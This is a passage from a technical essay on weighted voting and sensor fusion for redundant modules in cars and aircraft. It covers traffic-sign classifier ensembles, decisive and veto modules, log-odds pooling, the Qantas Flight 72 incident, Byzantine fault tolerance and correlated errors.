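| AlexNet alone | 45 | 33 | 52 | 539 |
| Majority | 17 | 16 | 15 | 338 |
| Weighted hard vote | 16 | 16 | 22 | 62 |
| Simple soft vote | 14 | 15 | 13 | 66 |
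| Weighted soft vote | 11 | 14 | 15 | 48 |

On the first split, the weighted soft vote made 11 severe errors, compared with 17 each for the majority vote and EfficientNetB0 alone. It was also more accurate than the majority vote, at 98.40% compared with 97.88%. But the difference in severe errors is only six images, and the majority vote's published safety score fits 16 severe errors better than 17.

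The majority vote was also at a disadvantage because it used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest of the three classifiers, whenever all three disagreed. A simple soft vote doesn't need this default, so it is a fairer comparison. Compared with the soft vote, the weights prevented three severe errors on the first split and one on the new split.

Severity probably had little to do with even this small gain. The classifier with the fewest errors also made the fewest severe ones, so weights based on plain error rates would have been similar, at 0.14, 0.33 and 0.53. The researchers also gave GPT-4o, a language model, the severity levels and each classifier's errors and asked it for weights. Its weights were more even, at 0.206, 0.375 and 0.419. With these, the soft vote made 13 severe errors on the first split and 14 on the new one, and it was slightly more accurate on both splits than with the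 FMEA weights.

Under the ten-step attack, all the voting rules were right on about 61% or 62% of images, but the weighted soft vote made 48 severe errors and the majority vote made 338. Much of this gap probably arises because the majority vote defaults to AlexNet, which made 539 severe errors, when all three modules disagree, and an attack makes such disagreements more common. The simple soft vote, which uses no weights, made 66 severe errors. Under the one-step attack, it made slightly fewer than the weighted soft vote, 13 against 15.

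In the attack tests, Gao and colleagues compare the voting rules with AlexNet, which is a weak baseline. EfficientNetB0 alone made 118 severe errors under the ten-step attack. The weighted hard vote made only 62, although it gave exactly the same results as EfficientNetB0 on the unaltered images of the new split. The attacks on single classifiers and on voting systems therefore probably used different altered images, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

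The best evidence for the weights comes from a second dataset, of Arabic road signs. Before the attack, none of the voting rules made a severe error. Under the ten-step attack, the majority vote made 43 severe errors, the simple soft vote 38 and the weighted soft vote 15. The figures were almost the same under a stronger attack. VGG16 alone made 26, so on this dataset only the weighted soft vote made fewer severe errors than every individual classifier.

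### Why this can go wrong with mixed modules

The three classifiers look at the same picture and choose from the same list of signs, but in the example car, the same formula can give a module far too little weight. The map module reports 51% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 1% of clear roads. If misses have a score of 10, false alarms have a score of 1, and half of the test cases contain a hazard, the map gets a weight of 0.08 because its many misses count as dangerous errors. It gets this low weight even though its rare "hazard" votes are the strongest evidence in the car.

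If the test cases are realistic and only 1 in 1,000 contains a hazard, the map's weight rises to 0.72. Its misses barely affect its risk score because there are so few hazards to miss, and its low false-alarm rate gives it the best score. That weight is enough to decide every hard vote alone, and the car misses 49% of hazards. The modules and severity scores are the same in both cases, and only the mix of test data has changed.

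This happens because a single weight has to represent both how reliable a vote is and how much harm an error does. The cost-based rule keeps the two separate. With more than two options, it uses the severity scores when deciding, by calculating the expected score of each possible answer and choosing the answer with the lowest.

Suppose a soft vote gives a 55% probability that a sign is "speed limit 60" and a 45% probability that it is "stop". In the severity table of Gao and colleagues, mistaking either sign for the other scores 10, so answering "speed limit 60" has an expected score of 4.5 and answering "stop" has 5.5. Answering "danger" has an expected score of only 0.55, because mistaking a speed limit for a danger sign scores 1 and mistaking a stop sign for one scores 0. The rule picks the answer with the lowest expected score, so it picks "danger" even though the vote gave that sign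 no probability. This makes some sense as a hedge, since a car that expects danger will slow down. But the score of 0 for mistaking a stop sign for a danger sign is questionable, because a car that doesn't recognise a stop sign may drive straight into crossing traffic.

### Extra weight for a safety module

Designers can instead give one module the job of watching for danger and increase its weight when the stakes are high. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CockpitHAT*, use this approach to investigate failures of AI assistants in cars. They cite a car whose voice assistant correctly understood a command to turn off the lights and created a serious hazard by obeying it. Their system examines failures only after they happen, but its voting rule could also be used in a local decision.

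Four language-model "analysts" read the record of a failure. One is always a safety analyst, and the system draws the other three at random from six types, such as "conservative" and "skeptical". Each analyst names the software agent at fault, the step where the error occurred and the type of failure. It also rates the severity from A to D, the levels used in car safety, and reports its confidence.

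The vote has two stages. The first sets the severity, which is the highest rating from any analyst with a confidence of at least 0.3. The second decides the other questions by a vote weighted by confidence, in which the safety analyst's weight is multiplied by a factor that depends on the severity:

| Severity | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor for the safety analyst | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.61 | 2.16 |

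If all four analysts are equally confident, the safety analyst can outvote two others at level D but not three. But if its confidence is 0.9 and each of the others has a confidence of 0.6, it outvotes all three by 1.94 to 1.80.

Wang and colleagues estimate severity separately to avoid a self-reinforcing loop. If the safety analyst's weight grew with its own severity rating, a high rating would make that rating more likely to prevail. Taking the maximum severity rating also prevents the other analysts from outvoting a specialist that raises an alarm.

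The separation is only partial because the maximum includes the safety analyst's own rating. If that analyst alone rates a failure as D, it still more than doubles its own weight in the second stage. To make the separation complete, the system would have to base the severity on the other analysts' ratings or on something no analyst controls, such as the car's speed.

Using the highest severity rating also makes exaggeration more likely. If each of four analysts independently overrates the severity in 10% of cases, the highest rating is too high in up to 34% of cases. The cap on the factor, a further safeguard, has no effect at the published settings. It would allow a factor of 4, which is enough for the safety analyst to outvote three equally confident colleagues.

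On 212 recorded failures, the system correctly identified the agent at fault in 78.3% of cases and the severity in 75.5%. For the 26 most serious failures, it got the severity right in 84.6%. That higher figure is weak evidence for the method, because a rule that always takes the highest rating will tend to do well on cases where the highest level is correct. Wang and colleagues tested their system by adding one component at a time, but did not test the safety analyst's extra weight by itself.

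### Who decides how serious a mistake is?

Gao and colleagues set the severity levels themselves. In the car industry, teams of experts follow the safety standard ISO 26262 and rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how hard it would be for people to avoid. A table converts these ratings into a level from A to D, or into no special requirement. This is equivalent to adding the class numbers of the three ratings, where a total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. The method resembles the cost-based threshold, which adds the logarithms of cost and frequency.

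Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, criticise the standard for leaving these ratings to expert judgement. Different teams rate the same hazard differently, and the same team may later change its rating. Manufacturers also have a reason to prefer low ratings, because higher levels require more expensive development. Khastgir and colleagues wrote explicit rules for rating severity and controllability and tested them in a workshop with safety experts. The rules reduced the variation, but any gap in them still left room for interpretation.

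Rules for estimating severity can be very simple. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for language models that analyse car hazards, includes a rule that assigns the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and otherwise estimates severity from the difference in speed between the two road users. A car could apply this rule while driving and use the result to adjust its threshold.

Medical physicists have measured how much the choice of experts matters. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026) had nine physicists from different cancer centres score 63 ways in which radiation treatment could go wrong. The physicists did not fully agree even after discussion. The researchers then identified the high-risk failures with a table that the car industry introduced in 2019, which puts most emphasis on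 severity. The table selected 8 failures when they used average scores and 38 when they used the highest score anyone had given.

Traditional FMEA multiplies the scores, which can also hide severity. In the same study, choosing the wrong version of a treatment plan, with a major change in dose, had a severity of 9 out of 10. Its risk product was 72, the same as for a collision between parts of the machine, which had a severity below 8.

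Experts may be wrong even when they agree. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* found no significant correlation between a hospital team's scores for problems with two antibiotics and the hospital's incident reports. The team's severity and probability scores were much higher than those in the reports, and the team overlooked missed doses, the most commonly reported problem. Language models may instead score risks too low. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated cybersecurity risks an average of 1.66 points lower than human experts did.

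How much such disagreements matter depends on where the scores enter the vote. In the formula of Gao and colleagues, modest changes can affect whether one model decides every hard vote alone. EfficientNetB0 does so with its weight of 0.573, but it would not if its weight were calculated on the half of the images that they used to measure the results, where it would be 0.48. If severe errors on those images scored 1 instead of 10, its weight would be 0.57, and if they scored 100, it would be 0.45.

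The cost-based threshold is less sensitive because it depends on the logarithm of the cost ratio. In the example car, any ratio between 1,117 and 10,049 leads to the same decisions, so two experts' estimates can differ by a factor of eight without affecting the car. Choosing the wrong rule near a boundary does little harm. If the true ratio is 1,000 and the car uses the rule for ratios just above 1,117, its expected cost is less than 4% higher than under the best rule.

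Designers can therefore show experts the misses and false alarms that each possible rule would produce, as in the table for the example car, and ask which combination is acceptable. The experts don't need to say exactly how serious a miss is relative to a false alarm.

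## When can one wrong module decide the outcome?

A module is decisive when changing its vote alone would change the outcome, given how the others voted. In a well-designed vote, different modules are decisive in different situations, and in most situations none is. If a rule makes one module decisive very often, every fault in that module becomes a fault of the machine. Designers can build such a rule without noticing, since the cause may be the weights, the threshold, how modules report confidence or how the machine filters numbers.

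### A weight above half the total

If one module holds more than half of the total weight, a hard vote that picks the heavier side always follows that module. In the traffic-sign system of Gao and colleagues, who derived their weights from how dangerous each classifier's mistakes were, EfficientNetB0 received 0.573, VGG16 0.301 and AlexNet 0.126. VGG16 and AlexNet together have 0.427, so they can't outvote EfficientNetB0 even when they agree.

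The published results for the weighted hard vote should therefore be identical to those for EfficientNetB0 alone. They nearly are:

| | Accuracy | Safety score | Severe errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 96.98% | 17 | 27 |
| Weighted hard vote | 97.13% | 96.96% | 16 | 27 |

The differences look like misprints, though the paper does not explain them. The two accuracies differ by a single digit. The safety score is 1 / (1 + risk score), which the error counts put at 97.12% for 16 severe errors and 96.97% for 17, so both printed scores fit 17 errors. The two rows match in every column on a new random split of the images and on a second dataset of Arabic signs. Gao and colleagues do not give the weights for those tests, but EfficientNetB0 presumably held more than half the weight in them too.

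Weighting the votes lowered accuracy slightly on the Arabic signs. The weighted hard vote was right on 99.39% of images, the same as EfficientNetB0 alone, while VGG16 alone reached 99.56% and a plain majority vote 99.57%.

A soft vote reduces this problem. With a weight of 0.573, EfficientNetB0 is certain to decide the outcome only if it gives its chosen sign a probability above 0.5 / 0.573, or about 87%. Below that, the other two models can outvote it if they agree and are confident enough. This is how the weighted soft vote, using the same weights, could make fewer severe errors than EfficientNetB0 alone.

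If the threshold is not half of the total weight, triggering and blocking have to be checked separately. A module can trigger action alone if its weight is at least the threshold, and it can block action alone if the other weights add up to less than the threshold. A module that can do both controls the outcome completely. In the example car with its original weights and a threshold of 0.40, the fusion module can trigger action alone but can't block it, because the camera and map modules together have 0.55, which is enough to meet the threshold.

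### A light module between two even sides

A small weight does not guarantee a small influence. Take the four-module version of the example car, with weights of 2.94 for fusion, 1.73 for the camera, 1.10 for the map and 0.41 for the weak fourth module. The total is 6.18, so the car brakes if the votes for braking add up to more than 3.09. The smallest winning combinations are

- fusion and camera (4.67)
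- fusion and map (4.04)
- fusion and the fourth module (3.35)
- camera, map and the fourth module (3.24)

A larger group wins only if it contains one of the listed groups. The camera, the map and the fourth module are interchangeable in the list, so they have equal influence, even though the camera has four times the weight of the fourth module.

The fourth module decides the outcome whenever the camera and map modules agree with each other and disagree with the fusion module, which happens in 6.75% of cases if errors are independent. The car misses 5.0% of hazards without the fourth module and 4.5% when the module works. If the module breaks and always reports a clear road, the car misses 8.6% of hazards, even though the module holds less than 7% of the total weight.

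Near-ties arise when the better modules contradict each other, which is probably more common in fog or glare than on a clear day. A weak module may then cast the deciding vote in conditions where nobody would choose to rely on it.

With the more even weights that GPT-4o proposed to Gao and colleagues (0.419, 0.375 and 0.206), any two classifiers outvote the third, so the rule is a plain majority vote unless all three predict different signs. In that case EfficientNetB0 decides because it has the largest weight, whereas under the researchers' majority rule the default, AlexNet, decides. The rules are otherwise identical, but one was right on 98.24% of images and the other on 97.88%, a gap of about 23 images out of 6,315. The choice of which module decides when all three disagree therefore had a larger effect than adding the safety-based weights to the soft vote, which raised the number of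 correct answers by only about five.

### A module that can block action

A module has a veto if the others cannot reach the threshold without it, even if the rule doesn't explicitly give it one. If the designers of the example car raise the threshold from 0.40 to 0.60 to reduce false alarms, the camera and map modules fall short with a combined 0.55, and the fusion module can now prevent braking. If the threshold is above 0.80, any one module can prevent braking.

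In the earlier calculation, the three-module car missed 39% of hazards when every module had a veto and all modules worked. If one module gets stuck on "clear", the car never brakes. The map module is in effect stuck on "clear" for any hazard that maps do not record. The runway assistant of Garib and colleagues also contains unplanned vetoes, because its weighted score needs both vision and speech to produce a caution.

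A module that can veto driving on can brake the car without the other modules' agreement, so a fault in it causes false alarms, whereas a fault in a module that can veto braking causes misses.

Preventing a single module from deciding the outcome is also risky, because the other modules can outvote a correct warning. deVadoss and Artzt describe a car with five modules, four of which classify an object on the road as a harmless plastic bag while the fifth mistakes it for a person and votes to brake. The car drives on, which they present as protection against a faulty module. But the votes would be the same if the object were a person and only the fifth module recognised it. If the voting threshold took into account how serious it is to hit someone, one alarm out of five could be enough to slow the car down.

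### One extreme probability

In a soft vote, a module can also decide the outcome through its confidence. Suppose three modules with equal weights report obstacle probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.001. There are two standard ways to combine them.

The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities. Here it gives 0.57, so an obstacle is more likely than not.

The geometric pool raises each module's probability to the power of that module's weight and multiplies the results. It does the same with the probabilities of a clear road, then rescales the two products to add up to 1. This is equivalent to averaging the log-odds. The three log-odds are 2.2, 1.4 and −6.9. Their average is −1.1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.25, so one module has outweighed the other two.

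If the third module reports 0.05 instead, the picture changes:

| Method | Third module reports 0.001 | Third module reports 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Geometric pool | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Sum of log-odds | 0.03 | 0.65 |

The last row is the Bayesian rule for independent modules, which adds the log-odds without averaging them and is more sensitive still.

In a linear pool, a module with a weight of one third can move the result by at most one third. The other two methods have no such limit, because log-odds grow without bound in magnitude as a probability approaches 0 or 1. A module that reports exactly 0 therefore has another unintended veto. It makes the result 0 whatever the other modules report, unless one of them reports exactly 1, in which case the formula is undefined.

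The linear pool is still not the better method in general, because a well-calibrated report of 0.001 is very strong evidence and averaging discards most of it. But it is hard to know whether the report is well calibrated. Engineers would need several thousand comparable cases to confirm that only about one in a thousand contains an obstacle, and a neural network can output 0.001 for a kind of scene that was never in its test data. The difference between 0.001 and 0.05 affects the braking decision more than anything the other two modules contribute, and it is also the hardest part of the evidence to check.

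### Zadeh's example

Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known case of this kind in 1979, as an objection to Dempster's rule of combination. Engineers have often used the rule to fuse sensor data. It comes from a theory of evidence in which a source may leave part of its belief uncommitted.

In the example, two doctors examine a patient. One gives a 99% probability of meningitis and 1% of a brain tumour. The other gives 99% for concussion and 1% for a brain tumour. Dempster's rule multiplies the doctors' probabilities for every pair of diagnoses, discards the pairs that contradict each other and scales up whatever is left. The only pair left is the one in which both doctors diagnose a tumour, and scaling raises its probability from 0.01% to 100%. The rule therefore concludes that the patient certainly has a tumour, although both doctors considered one very unlikely.

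Defenders of the rule reply that the inputs are at fault. Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that if the first doctor can truly exclude concussion and the second can truly exclude meningitis, a tumour is the only possibility left, and 100% is the correct answer. Bayes' rule gives the same result when the same diagnoses are given zero probability. If the doctors might be mistaken, the model should include that possibility. Glenn Shafer, who developed the theory, described how to do this in 1976, by moving part of each source's belief to "don't know".

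Assigning just 1% of each doctor's belief to "don't know" is enough to correct the result. The rule then gives about 49% each for meningitis and concussion and 1.5% for a tumour. In 1987, Ronald Yager proposed a different repair, which assigns the whole contradictory share to "unknown". The result in Zadeh's example is then 99.99% unknown, which reflects the doctors' disagreement but leaves a machine without a decision.

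Haenni's reply seems logically right, but it doesn't solve the problem for a car, because the voter can't distinguish a justified zero from one that a broken module sends. On either view, a voter shouldn't accept a probability of 0 or 1 from a component that can fail. The size of the contradictory share is also useful, since a value of 99.99% is a strong sign that at least one source is wrong.

### Means and medians

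Some modules report quantities, such as a distance in metres. If three modules report 80, 78 and 5,000 metres, the mean is 1,719 metres. Even if the faulty module has a weight of 0.1, its reading contributes 500 metres to the weighted mean. The shift in the mean grows in proportion to the error, so no positive weight is small enough to protect against every error.

The median, or middle value, is 80 metres here and would still be 80 if the faulty module reported five million. With three modules and one fault, the median always lies between the two good readings or equals one of them. However, if all three modules work and their errors follow a bell curve, the random error of the median is about 16% larger than that of the mean. A module with more than half of the weight also determines a weighted median, just as it determines a hard vote.

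### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, twice pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces both events to one faulty unit out of three and to software that failed to filter out that unit's errors.

The three units supplied the flight control computers with, among other things, the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wings stall, so the computers automatically lower the nose. For most quantities, they used the median of the three units. The angle of attack was an exception because sensors 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the fuselage and sensor 1 sat on the left. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, sensors 2 and 3 could both be wrong in the same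 way and outvote sensor 1. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with this procedure:

1. Every 40 milliseconds, the computer compared all three values. If one differed from the median by more than a set amount for longer than one second, the computer ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. While the values were consistent, the computer used the average of values 1 and 2 and limited how fast the result could change.
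3. If value 1 or 2 jumped away from the median, the computer held the last good result for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the 1.2 seconds were over, it took one new average of values 1 and 2, without comparing them with the median and without limiting the change.

The procedure handled a lasting fault, because the computer rejected the unit after one second, before the hold ended. It also handled a single short spike, which was over by the time the computer took a new value. It failed if one spike started the hold and stopped within a second, and another spike was present when the hold ended.

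Unit 1 began to send spikes at 04:40:26 UTC, while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet. At 04:42:27, two of the spikes had the wrong spacing. The computer averaged a false value of 50.6 degrees with a correct one of 2.3 degrees and got 26 degrees. It then moved the elevators by 10 degrees to push the nose down. The stall protection contributed four of those 10 degrees, and a function that counteracts a tendency to pitch up at high speed contributed the other six. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' control inputs had no effect on the pitch.

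The aircraft reached 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 650 feet. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. A second, milder event followed at 04:45:08, and the crew landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, at 05:32. According to the ATSB, at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people were seriously injured, and hospitals treated another 39.

The two other units worked normally throughout, so the median would have stayed at about 2.3 degrees and the aircraft would have flown on. But the history of the design shows that using the median is not a complete answer. Airbus began with the procedure from its earlier A320, which had no 1.2-second hold. On a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were briefly wrong together, and the computer rejected sensor 1, which was right. Airbus redesigned the procedure to deal with this, but introduced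 the gap that one faulty unit exposed 17 years later.

In its safety assessment, Airbus considered false values that would push the nose down. It concluded that no single unit's failure could cause this, only a simultaneous failure of two units, and put the probability of that below one in a billion per flight hour. ATSB (2011) separately found that the assessment did not fully consider frequent spikes from one unit. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but had only ever seen a few on any one flight.

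The accident remains the only known case in over 28 million flight hours, so the design was very reliable. Unit 1's type of fault appeared three times in 128 million hours of operation. An AI perception module is a harder case because an image network that detects a pedestrian in one frame and loses them in the next produces a similar on-and-off pattern, probably many times a day. A filter that can handle modules that fail once or permanently may not handle one that fails intermittently.

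ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes Airbus's remedy, which still uses the average of sensors 1 and 2. It removes the 1.2-second hold and adds checks for inconsistent or oscillating values. If a unit fails these checks, the computer ignores it for the rest of the flight. The system therefore depends more on rejecting bad units, which leaves fewer units to compare. When Airbus reviewed how the computers handled other quantities, it found several minor weaknesses, all in situations where one of the three units was already out of use. With only two units left, a voter can detect that they disagree but can't tell which one is wrong.

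### Limits on weights and confidence

The obvious defence against a dominant weight is a cap. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, use one in a system where language-model agents vote on which component caused a failure, after it has happened. An agent's weight is

w = 0.25 + ½ × (1 − d / N)

N is the number of components that could be at fault. An agent that accuses only itself has d = 0 and a weight of 0.75, and d grows as an agent's accusation moves further from that. The researchers kept every weight between 0.25 and 0.75 so that every vote has some influence and no agent can dominate completely.

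Limiting how high or low each weight can be does not guarantee that no voter can decide the outcome alone. If three voters have weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, the first holds 60% of the total and always wins. With n voters, a limit on the ratio between the heaviest and lightest weight rules out control by one voter only if the ratio is below n − 1. A ratio of 3 prevents this with five or more voters, can produce a tie with four and is too high for three.

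Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compared their weights with equal weights and got the same results for every dataset, model and version of the procedure. Their weights were too similar to matter. Among 15 components, an agent that accuses one other component has a weight of 0.68, against 0.75 for an agent that accuses itself. The comparison is good evidence that this system needs no weights, but it is little evidence about whether a cap protects against a faulty module, because no agent would have dominated without a cap.

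For three modules, the useful cap keeps each weight below the sum of the other two. In the example car, this means lowering the fusion module's weight from 2.94 to just under 2.83, which turns the vote into a two-of-three majority and reduces accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. A cap doesn't address near-ties or remove a veto that comes from a high threshold.

The voter also needs a separate limit on each module's confidence. If it treats every probability below 0.05 as 0.05 and every one above 0.95 as 0.95, no module can contribute more than 2.94 in log-odds in either direction. In the example with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.001, the first two modules prevail if the lower limit is above 0.027, whether the voter adds or averages the log-odds.

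The module's failure rate gives a rough idea of where the limit should be. Suppose a module is broken 1% of the time and its answers are then no better than a coin toss. Even if it never errs otherwise, its answers are right only 99.5% of the time, so a reported confidence of 99.99% is too high. However, the limit also keeps a working module from making full use of overwhelming evidence. If braking requires a high total because hazards are rare, a camera with a clear view of a pedestrian may no longer be able to reach that total alone.

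### How many modules does it take to outvote a faulty one?

Suppose up to f modules may be faulty in any way, including sending whatever vote does the most harm. If one trusted voter receives every vote directly, the working modules only have to outnumber the faulty ones. That takes f + 1 working modules, or 2f + 1 in total, which is three for a single fault.

Without a central voter, the modules have to exchange votes and reach the same answer separately, and three modules are no longer enough to tolerate one faulty one. Suppose the camera module votes to brake, the map module votes to drive on, and a faulty fusion module sends "brake" to the camera module and "drive on" to the map module. Each working module counts a majority for its own answer, so one part of the machine brakes and another doesn't. Forwarding the messages they received doesn't help, because when the map module reports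 that the fusion module sent it "drive on", the camera module can't determine which of the two is faulty.

With a fourth module, the working modules can agree even if one is faulty. If the sender is faulty, the three receivers forward what it sent them to one another, so they all hold the same three reports and take the majority. If a receiver is faulty instead, each working receiver still has two matching reports out of three. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that 3f + 1 is the minimum number of modules needed to tolerate f faulty ones when messages are unsigned.

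DeVadoss and Artzt point out that digital signatures make it possible to detect a module that sends contradictory messages. Fewer modules can then be enough, if every message arrives within a known time. The protocol they recommend does not assume this time limit, and even with signatures it needs 3f + 1 modules to tolerate f faulty ones. A module cannot wait for all n votes, because f of them may never arrive, so it has to act on n − f. Up to f of the votes it receives may be false, and the remaining n − 2f must still outnumber them.

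A decision in a group of 3f + 1 then needs 2f + 1 matching votes. Any two groups of that size share at least f + 1 modules, so at least one working module belongs to both, and it won't vote for two different answers. deVadoss and Artzt are less careful in their example of five modules and one fault, which lets the machine act once "at least 3 (or 4)" have agreed. Three votes are enough with a trusted central voter. If the modules exchange votes among themselves, four are needed, because two groups of three may share only the faulty module.

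All these numbers are based on the assumption that working modules give the same answer, which is reasonable for identical computers but often false for modules of different kinds. If only the fusion module can detect a fallen ladder, the camera and map modules are both wrong about the road even though neither is broken, and a system designed to tolerate one fault already has two. The protocol then makes all the modules agree on a wrong answer.

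Sharing opinions can also make modules less accurate when they can influence one another. In one test by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, twelve language-model agents in a simulated trading firm had to find out which of them had caused a failure. When the agents voted privately, two of the three models tested identified the culprit in 85% and 83% of cases. When each agent first read what the others suspected, accuracy fell by 49 percentage points for both models. Most agents had noticed a harmless oddity in one analyst's data, and after reading about it from the others, many added that analyst to their accusations. In two other test environments, sharing had no significant effect on accuracy. Unlike a camera network, a language model used as the knowledge module reads reports, so it is safer to collect its vote before it sees any others.

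### When the voter is at fault

With a trusted central voter, 2f + 1 modules are enough to tolerate f faulty ones. This result depends heavily on the voter being trustworthy, because the voter has more control over the outcome than any module does.

Designers can duplicate the voter, as Airbus did on the A330, which has three primary flight control computers. Each computer has two channels that check each other and run software written by different teams. On Flight 72, these checks partly worked. The two channels read the sensors at slightly different moments, so their results diverged during the first pitch-down, and the system switched control away from the first computer. But the computer in charge three minutes later followed the same procedure, received the same kind of spikes and pushed the nose down again. The teams had worked from the same specification, which contained the error.

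A simple voter is easier to get right because a vote among three yes-or-no modules has only eight patterns to check. The A330's filter had a memory of 1.2 seconds, or 30 readings. Even if each reading from one unit could only be normal or a spike, there would be more than a billion possible sequences, and the dangerous ones were those with two spikes a particular interval apart. Airbus told the investigators that it was impractical to simulate or test every combination of inputs.

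## What happens when several modules are wrong together?

A two-of-three vote corrects any single wrong module, but if two modules make the same mistake, it overrules the one that is right. How much protection a vote gives therefore depends on how often the modules are wrong on the same cases. Modules with separate hardware and software can still share errors, for several reasons:

- They use the same input, as the example car's camera and fusion modules do. The map module needs the car's position, and if the fusion module uses it too, one bad satellite fix affects both.
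- One module uses another's output. Some fusion modules receive the camera module's conclusion instead of the raw image, so they can inherit its mistakes even when the lens is clean.
- They learned from the same data. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, combined 17 models that answer questions about images. Models from the same family share training data, architecture and training methods, and their errors overlap more than those of unrelated models. Networks for different sensors can also share data. If engineers label camera and radar recordings with the same tool, both networks learn the tool's mistakes.
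- They work in the same conditions. Fog makes cameras and lidar worse at the same moment.
- They follow the same specification, which is why separately written software on Qantas Flight 72 contained the same flaw.

Using different kinds of modules removes some of these causes. Radar still works in fog, for example, but using a different sensor doesn't help if the specification requires every module to ignore the same kind of object.

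### One camera error, counted twice

The example car's fusion module is wrong in 5% of cases and its camera module in 15%. If their errors were independent, the two modules would be wrong together in 0.75% of cases. Suppose instead that the fusion module uses the camera module's output and repeats a quarter of its errors (an invented figure). The two are then wrong together in 3.75% of cases, five times as often, although each module's own error rate is unchanged.

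A plain majority vote is now wrong in 6.9% of cases instead of 5.4%. The fusion module alone is wrong in 5%, so the vote has become clearly worse than its best member.

The log-odds weights are also wrong. When the fusion and camera modules agree, their weights add up to 2.94 + 1.73 = 4.67. But both are right in 83.75% of cases and both wrong in 3.75%, so the log-odds that they are right when they agree are only ln(83.75 / 3.75) = 3.11. The camera's vote adds only 0.17 to the fusion module's 2.94 because the fusion module already takes that vote into account.

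When the camera and fusion modules disagree, the fusion module is right in 90% of cases, compared with 77% if their errors were independent. It has received the camera's conclusion and reached a different one, presumably because its other sensors gave strong evidence. A disagreement therefore counts for log-odds of ln(9) = 2.20 in the fusion module's favour.

The best weights must add up to 3.11 and differ by 2.20, so fusion gets 2.65 and the camera gets 0.45. The camera loses three-quarters of its weight even though it is no less accurate than before. The map's errors are still independent, so its weight stays at 1.10.

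With even odds and equal costs, the fusion module would still decide every vote. The changes matter once the threshold takes costs into account. As before, hazards are present in 1 of every 1,000 moments. The table shows how many times worse a miss must be than a false alarm for braking to be the better choice.

| Modules that vote for braking | If errors are independent | If fusion repeats a quarter of the camera's errors |
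|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 15 |
| Fusion and camera | 28 | 134 |
| Fusion and map | 99 | 37 |
| Fusion only | 894 | 333 |
| Camera and map | 1,117 | 2,997 |
| Camera only | 10,049 | 26,973 |
| Map only | 35,853 | 7,437 |
| None | 322,677 | 66,933 |

The map module is the least accurate of the three, but its support for the fusion module is now worth more than the camera's because it adds new evidence. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, designers who assume the modules err independently will let the car brake when the fusion and camera modules agree, even though the evidence is too weak to justify braking.

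The camera's best weight is close to zero if the fusion module repeats about 30% of the camera's errors, and negative if it repeats more. A negative weight is correct in theory but depends on a very precise estimate of how the two modules err together. Designers who lack such an estimate can remove the camera's separate vote or stop the fusion module from using the camera module's conclusion.

### Merging estimates when the dependence is unknown

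Often nobody knows how much two modules depend on each other. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published covariance intersection, a cautious method for this situation, in 1997. It applies to estimates of quantities, such as an obstacle's position, rather than to yes-or-no votes.

Suppose two modules report positions a and b. Each also reports a covariance matrix, A or B, which describes how uncertain its estimate is in each direction. If the errors are independent, the inverses of the matrices add up:

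C⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + B⁻¹

C is the uncertainty of the merged estimate. If b is only a copy of a, this formula halves the variance although the machine has learned nothing new. Covariance intersection uses a weighted average instead of a sum:

C⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹

c = C(ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b)

Here c is the merged position and ω is a number between 0 and 1, which the machine sets to make C as small as possible. If A and B do not understate the modules' uncertainty, C does not understate the uncertainty of the merged position, however strongly the errors are correlated. The method has its name because, if each uncertainty is drawn as an ellipse, the new ellipse encloses the area where the two overlap.

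For a single quantity, such as distance, covariance intersection keeps the more precise estimate. The method becomes useful when the modules are good at different things. Suppose the camera locates an obstacle to within 0.5 metres sideways but only 5 metres in distance, and a fusion module that relies mainly on radar does the reverse. Covariance intersection gives an uncertainty of 0.7 metres in both directions. The formula for independent errors gives 0.5 metres, which is too optimistic if the errors are correlated. The drawback of the guarantee is that the machine reports 0.7 metres even if the errors are independent.

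For probabilities, the corresponding rule is the geometric pool, with weights that add to 1. If the camera module reports a 90% probability of an obstacle and the fusion module just passes this on, adding their log-odds gives 98.8%, while the geometric pool gives 90%. But if the reports are independent, 98.8% is correct and the geometric pool loses half of the evidence.

### How many independent votes are there?

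A simple formula measures how much information correlated modules provide together. Suppose each of n modules has an error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is r. The variance of their average is then

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For m independent modules it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A group of n modules with correlation r is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent modules. Nine modules with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that number above 1/r, which is 2 here. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) uses this formula for groups of language models and credits it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys.

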